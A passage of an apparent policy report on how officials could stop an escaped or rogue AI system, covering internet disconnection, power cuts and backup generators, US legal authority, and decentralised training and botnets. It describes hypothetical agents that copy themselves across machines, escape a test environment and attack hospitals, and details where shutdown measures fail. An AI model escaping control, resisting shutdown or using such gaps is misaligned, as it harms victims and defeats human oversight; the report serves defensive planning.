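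A network's registered location can also be wrong. Heywood and Martins (2026), in *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured*, listed the cloud company Arvan among the networks that stayed up, and linked the pattern to a government scheme that gave favoured users access. But Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 98% of the routes to Arvan's network ran through foreign sites. Most of Arvan's traffic had never passed through the gateway, so the fact that its network stayed up is weak evidence about the scheme.

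Recovery is similarly hard to measure. On 27 May, the day after Iran began restoring internet access, the monitoring group NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of its earlier level, while the analysis firm Kentik put traffic at only about 40%. Filterwatch (2026) reports that Kentik's figure was about 60% a day later. NetBlocks and Kentik could both be right, because a phone may have a connection that is too slow or too heavily filtered to be much use.

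Checking a single data centre is easier because the investigator can go inside. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Measure first.** Before the cut, record which of the site's machines answer from outside and how much traffic each line carries. A machine behind a firewall may never have answered, so its silence afterwards would prove nothing.
2. **Test from several networks.** After the cut, contact the machines from different countries and carriers. If something answers, ask it for a file or security certificate that only the real machine has.
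3. **Check each link.** Read the traffic counters on the site's own equipment, and ask every carrier, mobile operator and satellite company for theirs. The companies' figures matter more if an agent may have tampered with the site's equipment.
4. **Search for radio signals.** A scan of the building can reveal a wireless link that appears on nobody's list.
5. **Watch the victims.** If the attacks stop when staff unplug the last line but resume an hour later from a new address, another copy has probably taken over. If they never pause, either the site still has a link or the investigators have disconnected the wrong building.

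### Could anyone shut down the whole internet?

Closing one site would not be enough to stop an AI system that had copied itself to machines in many countries. Vermeer examines what the United States could do, quickly and alone, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened the survival of humanity or the US government. His paper tests three of the "wild options" that he told Vox people suggest for such scenarios: shutting down the global internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue system.

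**Shutting down the internet.** Vermeer considers an attack on each layer: routes, names and physical links.

The routing attack would require control of nearly all the *Tier 1* networks, the large carriers that can reach the whole internet without paying another network for access. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change. The rogue AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks. Using the digital certificates that protect some routes would be easier but would have a limited effect, because few networks use the most secure version of the system.

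Disabling domain names looks more practical. Nine of the 12 organisations that run root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all 12 cooperated, caches would keep many names working for about a day. Software can also store numerical addresses and do without names. Washington could shut down the name system more easily than any other part of the internet, but people need it far more than a capable AI does.

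Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI to get around, but it is far too large a job, requiring thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, private lines and connections within each country would remain. Where these are slow, they would hamper copying a model much more than sending it orders, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

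**Setting off nuclear weapons in space.** A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an *electromagnetic pulse*, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The fast first part of the pulse does the most damage to electronics. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce that to 50 volts, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer concludes that the only way to know how much equipment would fail is to set off a weapon.

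The number of weapons is another difficulty. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it at that strength would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The pulses could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Meanwhile, other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people need more than the AI does, especially if the AI had shielded machines or backups. Vermeer points out that if officials knew which data centres to hit, they could cut the power to those centres instead.

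**Sending AI against AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of program for use against a rogue AI. *Digital vermin*, an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. *Hunter/killer AI* would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

The vermin and the hunter would both have to be good at breaking into computers. The vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them, and should ideally contain a kill switch, though the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter would have to defeat a capable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these two requirements conflict. The hunter's main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen capacity.

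Vermeer considers this the most promising of the three options but also highly speculative. The Hugging Face break-in has since made the hacking part less speculative, but the agents responsible had also escaped their test environment, which counts against deliberately releasing a more aggressive agent.

He suggests that governments could use the options in order, starting with specialised hunter AI, then limiting the internet, and using nuclear pulses only as a last resort. The hunter AI would come first because it needs working networks to reach its targets. He finds that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries before one happens.

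The paper is a preliminary analysis based on published research and reasoning, with no trials or simulations of its own. It also makes success unusually difficult by assuming that the AI is very capable and has already spread, and that the United States acts alone at short notice. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting a data centre's power, although he thinks they are probably essential. His pessimism about a global shutdown is convincing, but it does not apply to disconnecting a single building.

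### What keeps running after the cut

A machine can keep running after it is disconnected. An agent in an isolated data centre can keep working with the files it already has, and a training run that uses only that building's chips can continue. The agent can still affect anything on the local network, such as cooling equipment or door locks, and programs it started elsewhere may keep running too. Vermeer makes the same point about shutting down the whole internet, which might contain a rogue AI, but people would still have to remove it from every machine.

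In an AI emergency, engineers in different countries might need to compare evidence and send one another software fixes, and a national internet shutdown would stop them. When the Taliban cut off Afghanistan's internet, surveillance cameras failed and journalists could not reach the Taliban's spokesmen, according to Euronews' Arabic-language report *بعد أيام من الانقطاع.. طالبان تعيد خدمات الإنترنت في أفغانستان* (2025). Iran's January shutdown disabled the SIM cards of people it was supposed to exempt. These problems arose even though both governments had chosen when to cut access and faced no opponent inside the network.

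Disconnecting a single site also hinders defenders, though less than a wider disconnection would. When the agent loses its connection, security staff who monitor the site remotely can no longer see what is happening there. The operator therefore needs people in the building beforehand, with a way to communicate with the outside that shares no equipment with the suspect machines. They should save logs to separate storage, since the usual copies may no longer reach the company's other offices.

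Disconnection is still worth doing in many cases because it gives defenders time to shut the machines down in a controlled way or cut their power. Even if an agent is still running, it cannot steal from a hospital it cannot reach. Disconnection is much less effective against a system spread over thousands of hijacked computers, and it has no effect on machines that were never connected.

### The human-rights objection

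Most governments that disconnect people from the internet do so for reasons other than stopping dangerous software. Of the shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio counted in 2025, 125 happened during conflicts and 64 during protests, and 70 coincided with grave abuses such as killings and torture. By 12 February 2026, a rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings in Iran's unrest, many of which the January shutdown helped to hide. In one Myanmar township, people learned to run for shelter when their phones lost signal, because an air strike often followed.

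Access Now holds that "not a single shutdown is acceptable". In 2016, the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of internet access in violation of human-rights law and called on governments to stop (Internet Society, 2026). Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* (2026) adds that there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve their aims, which range from keeping the peace to preventing cheating in exams. Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) found that exam-time cuts in Sudan were the most frequent government shutdowns that Cloudflare recorded in the second quarter of 2026. Officials who can shut off a country's internet may well do so for problems that do not remotely justify it.

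An AI emergency would give governments a new and respectable reason to shut down the internet. That claim would be hard for anyone outside government to check, because the evidence might be secret and the shutdown would make reporting difficult. Governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025, and the Taliban blamed theirs on worn-out cables.

These objections are very strong when the target is a whole country, but much weaker when it is a rack of servers. Unplugging the rented machines in the hospital scenario would interrupt one company's business and leave everyone else able to speak, read and call for help. Disconnecting a whole country would do far more harm and might work less well. It could stop an agent on foreign servers from reaching local hospitals, but it would also cut those hospitals off from records and suppliers abroad, and the agent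 could still attack other countries.

A law could allow narrow disconnections without giving the government power over the whole network. It could require each order to name the machines or addresses it covers and the harm it is meant to stop, and require officials to choose the smallest disconnection that would work. A judge could review each order within days, and the law could require the government to publish it, with a short delay if publication would help the attacker. The law should also require officials to check who else uses an address before they block it, because thousands of unrelated websites can share one.

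A government can later ignore written limits, so the design of the network matters too. Iran could disconnect 90 million people quickly because their traffic passed through a gateway that the state controlled. A country that built such a gateway to guard against rogue AI would give every future government the same ability. Keeping the switches in individual data centres, with staff who have practised using them, would make a nationwide shutdown slower and harder. That would be a disadvantage in Vermeer's worst case, but he doubts that a global shutdown would work in that case anyway.

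## Cutting the electricity

A machine that keeps working without an internet connection still needs power. But engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails, so if a utility disconnects one, its generators will usually start and its computers will stay on.

### What happens when the grid supply fails

Electricity from the grid passes through transformers, which lower its voltage, and then through an *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS), which stores energy. Most servers can run for only about 20 milliseconds without power, so the UPS has to take over almost instantly.

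| Time after the grid fails | What happens | What powers the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 milliseconds | The UPS detects the drop in voltage and takes over | Batteries, or a spinning flywheel |
| First few seconds | The generators receive a signal to start | Batteries or flywheel |
| Usually within a minute | The generators take over the servers and the cooling | Diesel generators |
| Hours to days | Staff watch the generators and order more fuel | Stored diesel, then deliveries |

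The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes three common designs for backup power at data centers. Some sites have large battery systems that each support 2 to 5 megawatts. Others put a battery unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in every server rack. In the third design, a heavy flywheel keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Battery systems usually return to the grid as soon as its voltage recovers, but staff typically have to switch a flywheel system back by hand.

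After the first minute, the limit is fuel. Take a data centre that draws 100 megawatts and stores enough diesel for 48 hours:

1. 100 megawatts for 48 hours is 4,800 megawatt-hours, or 4.8 gigawatt-hours.
2. A diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so the site needs about 1.3 million litres.

That is about 37 road tankers' worth. To keep running beyond 48 hours, the site would need another tanker roughly every 80 minutes, so officials could in principle shut it down by blocking deliveries.

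The fuel would last far longer if an uncooperative operator switched off most of the machines. At one megawatt, enough for about 90 eight-chip servers, 4.8 gigawatt-hours would last 200 days. Large generators waste fuel when they run at low power, so it would run out sooner, but it could still last months. Waiting for the tanks to empty could therefore stop a large training run within days but leave a few copies of a finished model running.

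### The Virginia data centres that left the grid

In northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated, accidents have already shown what happens when many sites lose grid power or switch away from it at once.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Equipment on the line cut the power, then repeatedly tried to restore it, which is normal because many faults clear quickly. This fault was permanent, so the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 66 milliseconds or less, but data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts in total switched to backup power. NERC found that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them.

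Most of the lost demand, about 1,260 megawatts, disappeared at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. Many of the data centres had controls that counted disturbances. After three within a minute, the controls moved the site to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand, which took hours.

A larger event followed at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure put another 230-kilovolt line out of service. Data centres withdrew more than 3,000 megawatts of demand, according to early reports. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., later put the total at about 3,800. Demand across its region fell by nearly 4%, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. The event was the largest of its kind PJM had experienced, and more than twice the size of those in July 2024 and February 2025.

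A sudden loss of demand is dangerous because power stations are still producing electricity that nobody is using. The grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz, and its voltage rises too, which can damage equipment or cause more disconnections. In 2026, the disconnection of 2,970 megawatts of data centres pushed up the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the rules allow.

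A successful transfer can pass almost unnoticed inside the buildings. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), an Amazon Web Services engineer writes that the equipment does what its owners set it to do and the facility keeps computing. He argues that each site's settings were reasonable on their own but that nobody had coordinated them, so thousands of similar devices reacted together.

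These accidents are good evidence that cutting the grid supply would not quickly stop a well-equipped data centre. They are weaker evidence of how long one could run without the grid, because the sites could return to it within hours, before their fuel ran out.

A single 200-megawatt data centre would have accounted for about 0.2% of PJM's demand on the morning of the July 2026 event, and the grid could easily handle losing that much. Disconnecting dozens of large sites at once could recreate the event. Officials would need to stagger the cuts to give PJM time to reduce generation. They would also have to plan the reconnection, because NERC warns that large customers who reconnect too fast can unbalance the grid again.

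Regulators are now trying to prevent such accidents. Rules for large users in Texas took effect on 1 August, and PJM expects national requirements in 2027 for data centres to stay connected through brief faults. A data centre that meets them should stay on grid power during a dip of a few milliseconds, but it will still start its generators if the power stays off.

### The operator's switch and the utility's switch

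A utility disconnects a building upstream of its backup system, so the generators can still power the servers. The data-centre operator can cut the power between the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and the servers, so that the generators can't power them either.

| | Operator's switch | Utility's switch |
|---|---|---|
| What it disconnects | A server, a rack, a room or the whole site | The whole site, and sometimes its neighbours |
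| Effect of backup power | None, if staff cut the supply after the last battery | Keeps the site running |
| Time until the servers stop | Seconds to minutes, once staff are in place | Hours to days, or longer if the site uses less power |
| Other equipment | Cooling, cameras and other customers can stay on | Everything moves to backup power together |
| Main weakness | The operator may refuse, or may have lost control of its systems | Generators start automatically |

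The position of the last battery matters. At a site with a battery in every rack, someone who opens only the switch feeding the rack will leave its servers running until that battery is empty. An operator stopping a suspect system would work in roughly this order:

1. Save the logs, and shut the machines down normally if nobody has tampered with the controls.
2. Cut the power to the suspect racks by hand, including any batteries inside them. Lock the switches open, as electricians do during repairs.
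3. If the whole site has to stop, disable the generators' automatic start before the utility disconnects the building.
4. Measure the current at the servers to check that they are off.

The utility's meter can be misleading at the last step because it reads zero as soon as the site leaves the grid, even if every server is still working. Running generators, warm exhaust air from the cooling system and fuel deliveries are signs that the cut has failed.

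### Sites that generate their own power

Some developers are building power stations beside their data centres rather than waiting years for a grid connection. In July 2026, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cited a count by the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge of 12 projects that would rely mainly on their own generation. Their announced capacity totalled about 10.6 gigawatts, an average of nearly 900 megawatts each. In a broader count, the research firm Cleanview found 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, that planned to generate at least some power on site.

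Most of this capacity does not exist yet, and the energy investor Jigar Shah expects that much of it will never be built. New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt campus in Oracle and OpenAI's Stargate programme, which could delay the campus by years. Another Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment.

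AI training also puts an unusual strain on generators, because hundreds of thousands of chips can start and stop heavy work together. *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) quotes an energy executive who says half the demand of a one-gigawatt site can come and go every few seconds. Engineers have found cracks in gas turbines, and some operators have had to replace batteries within weeks. A data-centre financier told Malik that some data centres were available only about 80% of the time.

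According to T&D World's *Report Examines Impact of AI Growth on U.S. Power Network*, large AI operators require power 99.999% of the time. That allows about five minutes of downtime a year, whereas a site with power 80% of the time would lose 73 days. Such unplanned outages would slow a training run, but they would not let officials stop one when they choose.

A utility can't cut power to a site that never connects to the grid. Cutting off its gas may work instead, since most of these projects plan to burn natural gas, and a pipeline company can close a valve. But a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July and kept running on diesel. Officials would have to stop both the gas and the diesel, or get the operator to turn off the servers.

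The Virginia site was easy to notice. Neighbours complained of burning lungs and 60-decibel noise from its generators, and a local official called for new laws to regulate them.

Energy Central reports that New Hampshire has exempted off-grid electricity providers from utility regulation, and that the governors of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia proposed faster approval for data centres that supply their own generation. These measures make sense as energy policy because they leave more grid power for households, but they also make a data centre harder to shut down from outside if its generators are on site.

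### Could US authorities lawfully cut the power?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut power to an escaped AI system. Their test case is the agent attacking hospitals from rented servers, which they chose because it is serious but not catastrophic. Officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation, but they would have less excuse to do so for an agent that was stealing from a few hundred organisations.

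The developer's licence covers only what the smaller company may build and sell, so the developer cannot use it to stop the agent. The agent's new credentials are under that company's own verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what to cancel. If the company and the data centre will not act voluntarily, cutting the power starts to look attractive.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the agent may be hard to locate physically, and backup power may keep data centres running, as it did in two recent events. They also identify several legal and institutional uncertainties.

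A utility knows which buildings use its electricity, but it may not know who rents the servers in a shared data centre. Officials would probably need the operator's customer records even to identify which building to cut off.

Even if the utility obeyed at once, backup generators could let the agent go on attacking hospitals for days. Its rented servers might need only a tiny share of the site's fuel, while every other customer in the building would depend on the same generators.

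US electricity law divides authority among several bodies, none of which has a clear mandate to disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing.

| Body | What it can do | Why that may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Order temporary connections of power plants and lines in a war or emergency | The power is meant for supplying electricity |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Regulate transmission and grid operators | States control the terms on which most customers buy power |
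| PJM | Balance supply and demand | It says it cannot cut data centres off without others' cooperation |
| State regulators | Decide which customers lose power first in a shortage | A dangerous AI system is not a shortage |
| Local utility | Physically disconnect the site | It needs a legal reason to cut off a paying customer |
| Court | Order the customer or operator to stop | A hearing takes time |

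The Energy Department's authority comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, the department used the section to order a Michigan power plant to keep running after state and federal regulators had found the plant unnecessary. An administration willing to interpret the section that broadly might try to use it against a data centre. But disconnecting a customer would require a much broader interpretation than keeping a plant open, and the data centre's owner could challenge the order in court.

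The department has issued many emergency orders this year, although for a different purpose. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six between May and July for two large grid operators, PJM and Southwest Power Pool, neither of which had needed to use the authority by then. An order in force from 13 to 16 October allowed PJM to direct backup generators to run as a last resort before declaring the highest level of grid emergency, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. A data centre that follows such an order stops drawing from the grid but keeps computing on backup power.

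In August, PJM proposed a procedure for making data centres reduce their demand or switch to their own generators before households lost power. It acknowledged that it could not currently impose this itself, according to a Reuters report that Slashdot quotes. On 9 October, FERC rejected a separate PJM plan that would have let large users connect without new generating capacity if they agreed to reduce demand before an emergency. FERC found that the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail electricity and appeared to discriminate against large customers.

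Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that the decision prevents PJM from singling out data centres to lose power before homes, hospitals or schools. FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power first, but said state regulators had to write the rules. Officials who cannot yet agree on who should lose power in an ordinary shortage are unlikely to agree quickly on whose power to cut to stop a rogue AI.

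Utilities can usually disconnect a customer without notice when faulty wiring endangers people. A data centre hosting a criminal agent may have safe wiring, so a cautious utility would probably ask for a court order first. Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

The conclusion is convincing for the chosen scenario. New powers over utilities would fix only part of the problem, because the backup generators would still start. If Congress or a state wanted to cut power quickly, it would do better to let a judge order the data-centre operator to turn off named servers, and to give officials a way to enter the building if the operator refused. Prosecutors could prepare the paperwork in advance, and a judge could be on call at night.

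### Conditions on a grid connection

Electricity is more useful as a lever before a data centre opens. A company planning a 500-megawatt site may wait years for a grid connection, and until it gets one it has a strong reason to accept conditions. A government could require it to:

- disclose who owns the site, who its main customers will be, and whether it will train or serve advanced AI models;
- identify services, such as hospital records, that a shutdown would interrupt;
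- install switches that can stop the AI servers even when the batteries and generators are working, and show that they work;
- report later changes, such as a new major customer or extra generators.

A separate AI or cybersecurity authority could certify that a site had met its conditions, so the grid company would not have to judge whether an AI model was dangerous. Utilities already rely on building and electrical inspectors in this way, turning on the power only after the inspectors have approved new wiring.

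Governments already regulate some computing through its electricity supply. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining of 50 kilowatts or more. If it discovers undeclared mining within five years of connecting a customer, it can apply different charges. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. Both rules show that an electricity customer may have to disclose more than how much power it needs, though neither concerns dangerous AI.

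Grid bodies are already arranging to collect some of the records that officials would need. PJM's new registry, which FERC approved on 9 October, covers users of 50 megawatts or more and will include each site's location and its schedule for increasing demand. Power Magazine reports that NERC's draft criteria would cover many sites of 20 megawatts or more. In May, NERC asked grid planners to collect data centres' UPS settings and the conditions under which the sites reconnect. Engineers want this information to prevent another Virginia event, but it would also help officials predict what a site would do after a power cut.

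Both thresholds would easily cover the 200-megawatt training run in the earlier example but would miss a one-megawatt site running dozens of copies of a finished model. Lowering the threshold to one megawatt would cover many ordinary businesses and still miss a single server in an office.

Existing agreements to reduce power use would also need rewriting. In June, FERC largely upheld an order requiring PJM to offer new services to large users that have generators beside them and can limit how much they draw from the grid. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes three such services. A data centre could meet such a limit by running its own generators, which would be fine for the grid but wouldn't stop an AI system. A shutdown condition would have to limit the power reaching the servers, whatever its source.

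Operators should also have to test the shutdown regularly. Malik reports estimates of lost revenue ranging from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars per minute, depending on the site and its work. A ten-minute test of a whole data centre might cost between tens of thousands and several million dollars. Testing one room at a time would be much cheaper and would still reveal a forgotten battery or a generator that restored power automatically.

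Strict conditions might push more developers off the grid, a serious risk while some states are making off-grid power easier to build. But companies that want reliable electricity still value the grid. xAI's first Colossus data centre started with its own gas turbines and later connected to the grid. Modest requirements, such as disclosure and an annual test, are unlikely to outweigh the cost of running a private power station. A state could also attach the same requirements to the pipeline and generator permits that off-grid sites still need.

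FERC's October decision suggests that a federal rule requiring retail customers to accept AI conditions could face the same objection about state authority, unless Congress passed a law to allow it. States could impose conditions themselves, but a developer could then choose a more lenient state.

*Can't we just unplug it?* argues that faster ways to shut down data centres would be only a "minor palliative" if an AI system's abilities grew so quickly that people noticed the danger too late. Connection conditions would not solve that problem, but they would help in slower, less dramatic cases, including the agent attacking hospitals, where the main difficulty is getting someone to turn off a known set of machines.

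New conditions would also have little effect on data centres that are already connected. A government could phase them in as operators ask for more power or change their backup systems. Until then, officials could ask existing operators to name someone who can turn off the servers at any hour, and check that the person can be reached by phoning one night without warning.

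## Stopping a system spread over many places and owners

Officials can't stop a system that runs in many buildings, or on machines belonging to hundreds of people, by calling one data-centre operator. A system with many owners is much harder to stop than one that a single owner runs in many buildings. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline everywhere with a single decision. But if a hundred people each control part of a system, officials have to persuade or compel enough of them to shut down their parts, or disable their machines, at about the same time. Anyone they miss may restart the system.

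Fable 5 was an easy case because Anthropic obeyed the order. Criminals who run networks of hijacked computers do not obey orders, and bitcoin mining has no controller to receive one.

### Networks of hijacked computers

A *botnet* is a network of computers that criminals have infected with software they control remotely. The owners usually don't know their computers are infected. Infected machines regularly contact servers for instructions, and police can exploit this by taking over those servers.

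| Botnet | Infected computers | How it passed on orders | What police did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million | From one infected machine to another | Redirected the machines to a substitute server | Nearly all active machines left the criminals' control, but a new variant appeared within weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | More than 1.6 million | Through several hundred servers | Seized the servers and sent out a file that removed the software | It returned after ten months |
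| Qakbot, 2023 | More than 700,000 | Through layers of servers | Redirected the traffic and sent out an uninstaller | New attacks appeared within four months |

The number of machines made little difference to stopping these networks. Police from eight countries cooperated against Emotet, but they did not have to visit 1.6 million homes and offices, because one group controlled all the machines. GameOver Zeus had no central server to seize, but investigators broke it up by inserting themselves into the exchanges between infected machines.

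All three came back in some form because the police had not caught everyone who could rebuild them. A takedown removes the running copies, but to prevent a restart, police must also get hold of the people, code or money behind them. Police also had to alter victims' computers, which in the United States required a court's permission. A government that wanted to delete an AI agent from thousands of private machines would face the same legal question.

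An AI agent might be harder to disable in this way. Ordinary botnet software does little without new instructions, whereas an agent that can plan for itself might carry on after losing contact with whoever started it.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to a shared public ledger, and the winners receive new coins. Anyone with a machine and electricity can join. In May 2021 China's central government called for a crackdown, and provincial authorities closed mining sites over the following weeks.

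| Date | China's estimated share of bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | About 75% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The figures up to 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group. Reuters reported the last one in November 2025, citing the mining-data service Hashrate Index. The zero is almost certainly wrong, because the Cambridge researchers locate miners by their network addresses and thought it probable that many had kept working in secret behind foreign addresses.

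The ban still cut the computing power of the whole bitcoin network by about half between May and July 2021. But the network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles to the number of machines taking part, so the puzzles became 28% easier in early July and the network kept running. Miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and by about the end of the year the network's computing power had fully recovered.

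A share of 14% also understates how much mining had returned to China. The network's computing power had grown about sixfold since 2021, so miners in China were doing roughly twice as much computing as before the ban, on more efficient machines.

China could shut down large cryptocurrency mines on its territory because local officials and utilities knew where the mines were. It could not shrink the worldwide mining network for more than a few months, or stop smaller operators from returning when cheap electricity made mining profitable. A country that banned AI training without other countries doing the same should expect similar results. Training is harder to spread across many sites than mining, though, because miners can work almost independently, while machines training the same model have to keep exchanging results.

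### How separate machines train one model

In a data centre, chips pool their results after every training step, often several times a second. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Training a model with 671 billion parameters at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years without special techniques, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

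In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each machine trains alone for many steps and then shares only the overall change. They found that machines could work separately for up to 500 steps with a small loss of quality. A newer method, SparseLoCo, also compresses what the machines send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe using it to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Each round worked as follows:

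1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone for 30 steps, on its own share of the text.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is its *update*.
4. Each compresses its update by keeping only the largest changes and storing them roughly. It adds most of what it left out to the next round's update, so that small changes accumulate instead of disappearing.
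5. Participants upload their updates. A program called a *validator* picks the useful ones, and everyone downloads those and applies the average.

The last step gives all participants the same model again:

new weights = old weights − average of the accepted updates

Most of the saving comes from step 4. The software divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers. Each number would normally take 32 bits, so a block would take 131,072 bits. The software keeps only the 64 largest numbers in each block and stores each in 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. The block then takes 64 × 14, or 896 bits, which makes it 146 times smaller.

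For the whole model, the arithmetic is:

- **Without compression:** 72 billion numbers at 4 bytes each make 288 gigabytes, which takes 6.4 hours to send at 100 megabits per second.
- **With compression:** 288 gigabytes divided by 146 is about 2 gigabytes, which takes under three minutes.

Since participants exchange updates only once every 30 steps, they send more than 4,000 times less data than if they exchanged full updates at every step.

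Downloading is the larger burden. With 20 participants, each has to download 19 updates, or about 37 gigabytes a round, which would take 50 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took only 70 seconds a round, after 20 minutes of computing, on connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads. These figures are consistent only if the limit applied to each chip rather than to each participant's whole server. The participants were therefore using good business internet connections, and each would have moved more than two terabytes a day, which an internet provider could notice.

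### How large Covenant-72B was

Anyone could join the run without permission, but taking part required a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 per round. By the measure in the US rule on remote access, twenty such servers, with 160 chips in total, have about half the computing power at which a supplier needs a licence.

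A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The largest known training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Today's largest runs are probably bigger. Covenant-72B used nearly five times the EU's compute threshold for a general-purpose model, but only about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

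The resulting model was competent, at the level of an older generation. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models had different training data and methods, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training over the internet. The scores still show that training this way can produce a usable model of this size.

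0G Labs (2026), a rival company, disputes Covenant's record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. Its press release does not give the amount of training text, and a larger model trained on little text can take much less computation than a smaller one trained on a lot. Even if its size claim is right, a project run with a state-owned telephone company is a poor example of a system that no one controls.

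### The weak points of an open network

Covenant's participants did not have to trust one another, but they all depended on a few shared services.

| What the run needed | Who could cut it off | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Online storage for exchanging updates | The American company Cloudflare | Everyone stops exchanging until the project moves to another service |
| The validator | Its operator | Nobody knows which updates to apply |
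| Payments to participants | Disputed | Participants lose much of their reason to stay |
| One participant's server | Its owner or cloud provider | Very little, because a replacement soon joins |

Chasing individual participants would be a poor strategy, as the last row shows. An average of 24 participants submitted updates in each round and only 17 had theirs accepted, so the run had participants to spare. Cutting off the storage would have affected everybody at once. Cloudflare could probably have done this within minutes, but the files were small enough for the project to move to another provider, perhaps within days. An authority would do better to combine the cutoff with an approach to the people running the project, and to ask storage companies to watch for its return.

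The payments came through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor in April 2026. It alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves still had authority over the network and called its decentralisation a lie, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). It complained, among other things, that Steeves had suspended the payments, but he said he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily settle this, but an official looking for a way to control such a system should check whether it is decentralised by asking who can change the software, the payments and the list of members.

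An investigator could also use Bittensor's public ledger, from which Lidin and colleagues counted participants, to see whether accounts were still active after a shutdown. The ledger lists account numbers, however, and an account can change hands. If the accounts became inactive but new versions of the model kept appearing, the run would have moved elsewhere.

Timing matters more than the choice among these methods. Cutting off the storage before publication would have interrupted the only run, but it would have had no effect once Lidin and colleagues had released the finished weights and several earlier versions for anyone to download.

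### Splitting the model itself

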